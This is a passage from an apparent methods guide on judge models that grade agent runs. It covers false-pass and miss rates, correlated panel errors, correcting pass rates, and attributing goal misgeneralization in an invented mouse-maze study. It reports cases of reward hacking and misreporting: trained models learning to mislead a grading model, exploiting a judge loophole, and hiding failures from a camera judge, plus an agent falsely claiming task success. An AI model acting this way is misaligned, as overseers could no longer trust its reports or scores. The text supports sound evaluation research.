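The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and missed 16.9% of the successes. Precision also depends on how many runs succeeded, so a precision of about 70% does not mean that f was 30%. If 30% of the runs had succeeded, for example, these figures would imply an f of about 15%.

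More recent judges seem to make the opposite error, missing successes, more often. On the same collection, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a group of newer general-purpose models had a precision of 77–89% but missed 35–65% of the successes. The models read a shortened text version of each page and no screenshots, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

Some false passes came from the agent's own account of what it had done. In one run, the agent was asked to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim and passed the run. A judge that receives only the recorded actions and screenshots can't make this mistake, although it may lack useful context.

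A judge's errors can also depend on which agent it grades. On one set of web tasks, the experts found that an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of runs and one based on Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge estimated their success rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, which reverses their order. A judge could also misrank mice from different training mixes in this way.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges with human labels on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small model that operates a web browser, and reports false passes and misses separately. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and reads the list of actions. The researchers' own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then finds the most relevant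 screenshots for each criterion.

| Judge and underlying model | f, 140 runs | m, 140 runs | f, 106 runs | m, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

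Switching to the newer model reduced false passes in both older judges but increased misses. This made WebJudge worse overall, because 1 − m − f, which determines how strongly a reward favours success over failure, fell from 0.45 to 0.36 on the larger set and from 0.48 to 0.45 on the smaller one. The Universal Verifier did best on both sets, but its developers had refined it against the 140 runs, so its false-pass rate of 0.08 on the other set is a better guide to new conditions than the 0.01 on those runs.

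### When the labels are wrong

Rosset and colleagues also compared each benchmark's usual judge with the Universal Verifier on thousands of runs without human labels. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, the usual judge's apparent false-pass rate was 23% for Fara-7B and 49% for GPT-5. However, the verifier itself missed 31% of true successes in the 106 runs, and GPT-5 probably has many more successes to miss. When the usual judge correctly passes a run that the verifier wrongly failed, that pass counts as false. If the verifier makes errors at the same rates on GPT-5's runs, this could account for most of the increase, so the figures don't establish that judges are more lenient towards stronger agents.

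Hand-written checks can also make a judge seem wrong when it is right, because they reject some successful runs. The official rules for the web tasks missed 44% of the successes that Lù and colleagues' experts found. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of OSWorld-Verified, a collection of computer tasks with scripts that check the result. Two annotators found no failed runs that the scripts had passed, but they identified 37 and 35 successful runs that the scripts had rejected, and agreed on 34 of them. In one rejected run, the agent had typed commands instead of using the graphical interface.

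It is much easier to check whether the mouse touched the cheese than whether an agent booked the right table. An experimenter who moves to tasks like booking should have people review a sample of the script's passes and failures and record their verdicts before they see the judge's. In Rosset and colleagues' study, people changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers think the reasoning helped people notice failures they had overlooked, but it could also have swayed some of them.

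### Replacing the judge between training and testing

Changing the judge can change the measured success rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in 50 of its 200 held-out runs. A judge with the same error rates as the GPT-4o version of WebVoyager's judge had on the 140 runs would count about 106 successes. With the GPT-5.2 version's error rates, it would count 43. An experimenter who trained the mouse with the older judge and tested it with the newer one could mistake the difference for a failure to generalize.

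When a score changes after someone replaces the judge, the new judge may be more accurate, biased in a different way, or weaker on some part of the test. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They compared eight judges on four collections of answers with human labels. Four of the judges were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other four were successive releases of MiniMax M2.

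Larger models were more accurate on some collections but not on others. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 68% for the largest. On PandaLM, a broader set, accuracy was 78% for the smallest and 77% for the largest. Between neighbouring versions, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a statistically reliable gain, and only on two collections. The MiniMax releases did not differ reliably from one another.

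The more accurate judges were also less biased. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 12–15% for the MiniMax models. A measure of length bias, based on adding harmless padding to an answer, fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. But even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. An experimenter who replaces one preference judge with another should therefore measure these biases again and present every pair in both orders.

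If a better judge becomes available after training, the experimenter can use it, but both it and the original frozen judge should grade the saved training runs and the held-out runs. The experimenter can then easily recognize a drop in scores that appears only when the judge changes.

### Using the same judge for training and testing

Keeping the same judge avoids this ambiguity, but the agent may have learned to satisfy the judge's errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and used its scores to tune smaller Qwen3 judges. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for training other language models, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

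When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, the rewards they gave rose throughout training, but the large model's scores eventually fell. An experimenter who tested the trained models with the same small judge would have seen steady improvement.

Models trained by judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by learning to mislead it. The researchers discovered this when they read the outputs; judging by the scores alone, reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem. The same outputs misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. In creative writing, it preferred the answers of one small trained model to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger system, about 90% of the time.

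Tests of the judges before training did little to predict their effects in training. After tuning, the reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more often than the non-reasoning judges did, yet the two kinds had very different effects in training.

To detect learned errors, the experimenter needs correct labels at several points in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gets these labels by using maths problems with known answers. Every 10 training steps, the researchers measured the share of outputs that were wrong but accepted by the judge, sorted by type. They counted only the rise since the start of training, to exclude the judge's initial errors.

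As a check, researchers built a judge that wrongly accepted any answer without the required box. One model began to exploit this error at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which the researchers had not primed to omit the box, omitted it only 5 times in 76,800 answers and never learned to exploit the error. This fits the argument that a judge's errors affect an agent only if it encounters them in training, though here five encounters were not enough.

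If the frozen judge passes a run in the mouse's held-out tests but the simulator fails it, the run may reflect a learned error. The experimenter can look for that error in the saved training runs.

### Whether a second judge or a panel helps

When no simulator can check the result, an experimenter might ask several judges and take a majority vote. Voting works well if the judges make mistakes on different cases, but language models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly:

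n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at φ = 0.391 are equivalent to only n = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could never raise n above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

The panel was right in 72.0% of cases. Its best member was right in 71.8%, and its nine members averaged about 67.5%. On two similar collections, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which judge is best. Identifying the best judge requires correct labels, and an experimenter who has them can use that judge instead of a panel.

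Other studies found the same pattern with different judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the four judges were right in 51–59% of cases overall, but in only 17–30% of the cases that all the other judges got wrong. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94–0.97 between repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model on LLMBar, so repetition mostly reproduced the original errors.

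None of these panels graded runs by agents, so the correlation for the mouse's judges could be higher or lower. In an invented example, two judges each pass 20% of failures and miss 10% of successes, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39 among failures and among successes. If a run must satisfy both judges, the false-pass rate f falls to about 10%, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. The miss rate m rises to about 15%. Together, these changes raise 1 − m − f modestly, from 0.70 to about 0.74.

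The benefit shrinks if one of the two judges supplied the reward. The other judge would pass about 51% of the failures that the training judge passes, compared with 20% of failures overall. If the mouse learns to produce only failures that the training judge passes, that judge will pass 100% of its attempts and the second judge about 51%, even though all of them are failures. Training against both judges at once would not remove the problem, because the mouse could still learn the errors they share.

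A second judge is more useful for finding runs that need checking. In this example, the two judges would disagree on about half of the mouse's failures, which would be a clear warning. A person can then label the runs where the judges disagree and a random sample of the runs where they agree, since the judges can agree on a wrong answer. The experimenter can use the labels from the random sample to estimate how often the judges make the same error and to correct the reported success rate.

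## Scoring held-out runs and attributing the failure

To explain why the mice failed, the experimenter has to know how often each group actually succeeded in the held-out mazes. The table ranks four ways to determine this, from most to least trustworthy.

| Source of truth | When it is defensible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | The goal is a physical fact that the program records, such as contact with the cheese | The coded rule may not match the intended goal |
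| Human labels on every run | No such record exists, and there are few enough runs to label | People disagree or overlook details |
| The judge's verdicts, corrected with human labels on a sample | There are too many runs to label | The judge's errors in the sample may differ from its errors elsewhere |
| A second judge | Only for choosing which runs people should check | It may share the first judge's errors |

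The simulator's record is the obvious choice for the mouse, but a coded rule can mislead when a task is harder to define. On two sets of web tasks, the official rules ranked an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL above one based on GPT-4o, while Lù and colleagues' experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher.

Human labels have errors too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 agent runs, with two to four students labelling each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. More than one person should likewise label each of the mouse's runs and discuss any disagreements, without knowing which group the mouse belongs to or what the judge decided.

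A second judge ranks last, even though different judges often make different mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues compared 13 judges of robot videos, two at a time. On average, both judges were wrong on 28% of the videos that at least one of them got wrong. But a majority vote of the three best judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, against 0.76 for the best judge alone. On precise assembly, the vote scored 0.55.

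### Correcting the judge's pass rate

If the experimenter knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra can turn its pass rate into an estimate of true success. Let p be the share of runs that the judge passes and θ the share that truly succeed. Sensitivity is 1 − m, the share of successes that the judge passes, and specificity is 1 − f, the share of failures that it rejects. Every pass is either a success that the judge recognized or a failure that it passed by mistake, so:

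p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

p = θ(sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. The denominator equals 1 − m − f, the factor by which the judge's errors shrink the reward for seeking cheese. If the error rates are the same for each group, the errors shrink differences in pass rate between groups by the same factor. The formula works only if the denominator is above zero.

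In an invented example, eight mice trained on the judge's reward at α = 0 make 125 held-out runs each, all in mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The judge passes 576 of the 1,000 runs. In the training mazes, its sensitivity was 0.90 and its specificity 0.95. With those rates, the estimate is:

θ = (0.576 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.526 / 0.85 ≈ 0.62

The experimenter then measures the judge's errors on the held-out runs themselves. The sensitivity is still 0.90, but the specificity is only 0.55:

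θ = (0.576 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.45 = 0.28

The same 576 passes therefore imply a true success rate of 62% or 28%, depending on where the experimenter measured the judge's errors. Someone who used the judge's error rates from training would conclude that the mice usually found the moved cheese.

### How precise the corrected rate is

Even if the held-out error rates were known exactly, the 28% would still be uncertain because the 1,000 runs are a sample. The standard error of the pass rate is √(0.576 × 0.424 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.45 raises this to about 3.5 points, so the 95% margin is about ±7 points. With a specificity of 0.95, the denominator would be 0.85 and the margin about ±3.6 points.

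The error rates are themselves estimates, which adds more uncertainty. If n is the number of runs that only the judge grades, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/n₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/n₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Lee and colleagues build confidence intervals from this formula, with small adjustments. They tested the intervals in 10,000 simulated evaluations for each of 21 true success rates, using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

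Suppose people label 200 of the mice's 1,000 runs, chosen at random, and the judge alone grades the other 800. The correction formula is only one way to use those labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with a method called prediction-powered inference, which can be written as:

θ = y + λ(p − p_L)

Here y is the share of successes among the labelled runs, p_L is the share of labelled runs that the judge passes, and p is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labels. With λ = 1, it is p minus the amount by which the judge overestimates the success rate on the labelled runs. A tuned version uses the λ that minimizes the variance. The margins below follow from the two papers' variance formulas.

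| How the experimenter uses 200 random labels | 95% margin around 28% |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±16 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±8 points |
| Labels alone | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned λ | ±5.8 points |

This judge adds almost no information to the labels, and the correction formula gives a much less precise estimate than the labels alone do. If the judge's specificity were 0.95, the tuned method would narrow the margin to about ±4 points.

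Lee and colleagues work out when the correction formula is better than labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85%, even if the judge can grade an unlimited number of runs. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human votes between pairs of model answers. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier dataset.

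### When labels from other runs are valid

Labels are expensive, but Lee and colleagues prove that old ones can be reused in the correction formula if sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled runs and the new runs. This means that the probability of each verdict, given the truth, must not change. The share of successes may change, because the formula takes only these two rates from the labelled runs.

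Other methods use quantities that depend on how many of the labelled runs succeeded. Suppose the experimenter deliberately labels equal numbers of successes and failures. Suppose also that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.55 everywhere, and that the true success rate in the new runs is 28%.

| Method | What must be the same in both sets of runs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
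| Judge's raw pass rate | Nothing, but the judge's two kinds of error must cancel out | 58% |
| Labels alone | The share of successes | 50% |
| Chance that a run succeeded, given its verdict | That chance, for passes and for fails | 45% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | The average gap between verdict and truth | 40% |
| Correction formula | Sensitivity and specificity | 28% |

For example, the judge passes 67.5% of the labelled runs although only 50% succeeded, a gap of 17.5 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts that gap from the judge's 57.6% pass rate on the new runs and estimates that about 40% of them succeeded. But a larger share of the new runs failed, so the judge passes more failures by mistake and the gap there is almost 30 points.

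This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who assume that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being scored. They prove that, under this assumption, prediction-powered inference is unbiased and, in large samples, more precise than the correction formula. An experimenter who can label a random sample of each group's held-out runs should therefore use the tuned version. The correction formula is for labels from other runs, and using it requires evidence that the judge's error rates were the same on those runs.

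### Why error rates differ between mice

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail, for instance if an answer's length or style affects the judge's verdict. It is likely to fail in a goal test, because a run that ends at the proxy may look more like a success than an aimless run does. In the example, the judge's verdicts depend strongly on where the run ended.

| Where the run ended | Runs | Passes | Pass rate |
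|---|---|---|---|
| At the cheese | 280 | 252 | 90% |
| In the empty corner | 680 | 322 | 47% |
| Elsewhere | 40 | 2 | 5% |

At α = 0, the cheese was in the corner of every training maze, so no training run could end in an empty corner. All the failures ended elsewhere, and the judge passed only 5% of them, so its specificity was 0.95. In the held-out mazes, the judge still passes 5% of the failures that end elsewhere, but most failures are now runs to the empty corner, which it passes more often, so its specificity falls to 0.55.

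It is also unsafe to measure specificity on one mouse's held-out runs and apply it to another's. Suppose a second mouse also reaches the cheese in 28% of runs but wanders aimlessly in the rest, and the judge passes 28.8% of its runs. With the specificity of 0.55 from the corner-seeking mice, the formula gives a true success rate of −36%. That result is obviously wrong, but the formula could give a plausible wrong answer for a mouse that sometimes wandered and sometimes ran to the corner.

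Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case of this with two language models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When the correction formula used the same judge error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

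Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but made the intervals too wide to be useful. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, and the difference between the models, with confidence intervals. A small difference does not prove that the models can safely share error rates. On maths questions, where the judges' error rates looked similar for both models and the true gap was 0.3 points, sharing them still produced false gaps of 6 to 9 points.

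Training an agent can change a judge's error rates even when the judge has no influence on the training. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that placed a cube in a tray. The arm's controller was repeatedly refitted to runs that the simulator had confirmed as successes. A frozen vision-language model also judged the runs, but its verdicts were not used in training. Success averaged 97.0% during training, compared with 66.8% for the untrained controller. But the judge passed 50.0% of the failures in which the arm was still holding the cube over the tray, up from 31.1%.

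After refitting, the arm in those failures more often held the cube below the tray's rim, where the camera couldn't see the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 runs with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with the cube above it. Refitting the controller to all its runs, successful or not, had already raised the pass rate for these failures by about 10 of the 19 points. Failures that the judge passed still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all runs, because the arm failed much less often.

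The experimenter should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each group of mice and each type of behaviour. "Holding the cube over the tray" was too broad a type for the robot, because it combined failures that the judge nearly always caught with failures that it nearly always passed. For the mouse, runs that end in the corner might need to be divided by wall colour or by distance from the cheese. Within each group, people or the simulator should label a random sample of each type of run, including types that seem easy to judge.

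Without a simulator record, the experimenter must sort runs into types using something observable in every run, such as its length or the last object the agent touched. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the pass rate within each type, then averaging the corrected rates, weighted by how common each type is. Some types need no correction because they already determine the outcome. For example, a run known to have ended in an empty corner is a failure whatever the judge's verdict.

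Labelling every type for every new agent can take a lot of work. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose an audit that needs fewer labels. They calibrate a judge's scores on one system, then label a small sample of each other system's answers and test whether the calibrated scores are right on average. The calibration passed for three other language-model systems and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose calibrated scores were far too high. GPT-5 supplied the scores treated as correct, so the study shows that the audit can detect disagreement between two judges, which is weaker evidence than a test against human labels. An audit of averages can also miss errors that cancel out, such as false passes in the corner and false failures at the cheese.

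### Reading the crossed groups

Once the experimenter has established true success, they can compare mice trained on the judge's reward with mice trained on the simulator's. The results below are invented. The middle columns show which target the mouse reached first in held-out mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The competence column comes from held-out mazes with the cheese in the corner.

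| Reward | α | Cheese (true success) | Corner | Neither | Judge's pass rate | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0 | 30% | 66% | 4% | 58% | 97% |
| Judge | 0 | 28% | 68% | 4% | 58% | 96% |
| Simulator | 0.25 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 87% | 97% |
| Judge | 0.25 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 71% | 95% |

At α = 0, the judge explains almost none of the failure. The mice trained on its reward did only 2 points worse than mice whose rewards were always correct, and both groups usually ran to the corner. The cause must be the training mazes together with the network's inductive bias, so this is goal misgeneralization. The judge passes 47% of the runs to the empty corner, but it gave those passes after training, when they could no longer affect the mice. Someone who had trained only the judge's group might have blamed the judge because of those passes.

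At α = 0.25, training with the judge's reward instead of the correct one lowers true success by 35 points. Mice trained with correct rewards nearly always found the cheese, so the mazes contained enough information to teach the intended goal. In most of the additional failures, the mouse went to the corner, and the saved training runs should confirm that the judge often rewarded that behaviour.

How much the judge's errors reduce true success depends on the mazes, so attributing a fixed share of the failure to the judge would be misleading. Raising α from 0 to 0.25 improved true success by 65 points with the simulator's reward and by 32 points with the judge's. The judge's errors therefore removed about half the benefit of the distinguishing mazes, but did little harm when there were no such mazes.

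The judge's own pass rates would have hidden much of this. They differ by about 15 points at α = 0.25, less than half the true gap, and they make the α = 0 mice appear to succeed more than half the time.

Lost competence doesn't explain the failures. All four groups reached the cheese in at least 95% of the held-out mazes where it was in the corner, and few runs in the other mazes ended at neither target. The brief retraining test described earlier would show whether the corner-seeking mice also meet the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization.

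Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment shows why the corner column matters. The success rates alone were only weak evidence that Robometer's reward had done harm, because the 95% interval for the difference in success rate between Robometer's reward and the simulator's ran from about −7.6 points to 0. The wrong-drawer failures were much clearer evidence. They also counted every run in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, even if it opened the right one too. The share of such runs rose by 15.7 points with Robometer's reward and 5.0 with the simulator's. Likewise, the experimenter should record whether a mouse visited the corner even if it reached the cheese.

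### How certain the comparison is

A margin of error that treats the 1,000 runs as independent is too narrow for comparing groups, because each group contains only eight mice and runs by the same mouse resemble each other. Luo and colleagues resampled whole training runs as well as test episodes to account for this. They also used an exact permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences from every possible assignment of the trained policies to the two rewards. With five policies per reward, the test gave p = 0.008 for wrong-drawer failures.

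Each pair of mice shares a seed, so the experimenter can use a sign-flip test, which compares the average within-pair difference with the averages under every possible combination of signs. Eight pairs give 256 combinations. If all eight differences favour the simulator's reward, the two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. The 2-point difference at α = 0 would probably not be significant, and the experimenter should report its confidence interval instead of claiming that the judge had no effect.

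The results for individual mice also matter, because an average of 60% could mean that every mouse reaches the cheese in about 60% of mazes, or that five mice reach it in 95% and three in 2%. In the first case, the mice may have learned in which mazes the judge accepts an empty corner. In the second, the judge's reward may be so weak that the random seed determines which goal a mouse learns.

### Results that leave the cause undecided

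Some results fit more than one explanation, and further analysis of the same runs will not show which is correct. The table lists the most likely cases and the extra run needed for each.

| Result | What could explain it | Extra run |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator-trained mice still run to the corner at α = 0.25 | Too little training, too few distinguishing mazes, or a network that can't see the cheese clearly | Train longer, then at a higher α, then with larger images |
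| The two rewards already give different results at α = 0 | Chance, or judge errors in ordinary mazes | Add seeds, then correct the judge's errors in training and retrain |
| The judge's reward does harm, and the judge made both kinds of error | False passes, misses, or both | Train one group with only the false passes and another with only the misses |
| The judge's reward does more harm than its average error rates predict | A pattern in the errors that mice can learn | Shuffle the errors among training runs |
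| Many runs end at neither target | Lost competence, or a goal that nobody listed | Retrain copies briefly on correct rewards, and build probes around the places where the mice stop |
| Mice run to an empty corner that the judge rewarded in training | The corner as a goal, or whatever the judge passes | Test the mice with another object that the judge wrongly rewarded |

The program can easily separate false passes from misses when it has the judge's and the simulator's verdicts for every run. To keep only the false passes, it rewards a run if either the judge or the simulator counts it as a success. To keep only the misses, it rewards a run only if both do. If agents trained with only the false passes run to the corner and agents trained with only the misses go to the cheese, the experimenter should look for a judge that is stricter about empty corners, even if it misses more successes.

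The shuffled errors are needed to interpret the invented results at α = 0.25. With this judge, as calculated earlier, a mouse that always seeks cheese earns on average about 0.11 more reward per run than one that always seeks the corner. If the mice behave in training much as they do in the held-out mazes, running to the corner 36% of the time lowers their reward by about 0.04 per run. The simulator-trained mice lose only about 0.005 per run to such mistakes. If the judge-trained mice had come equally close to the best reward, they would have run to the corner in only about 4% of distinguishing mazes. Either they learned less thoroughly, or they found a pattern that made running to the corner more rewarding than it is on average.

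Guan and colleagues used a version of the shuffled control. In each batch of runs, they randomly reassigned the judge's passes among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. This kept the numbers of false passes and misses the same, but the errors no longer depended on what the robot had done. In the mouse example, the same shuffle would make false passes as likely after aimless runs as after runs to the corner. If the new mice find the cheese, the harm came from the pattern of the errors, not their number. Guan and colleagues got mixed results across eight combinations of judge, task and camera view, and several comparisons were inconclusive, so an experimenter needs to run the control to find out.
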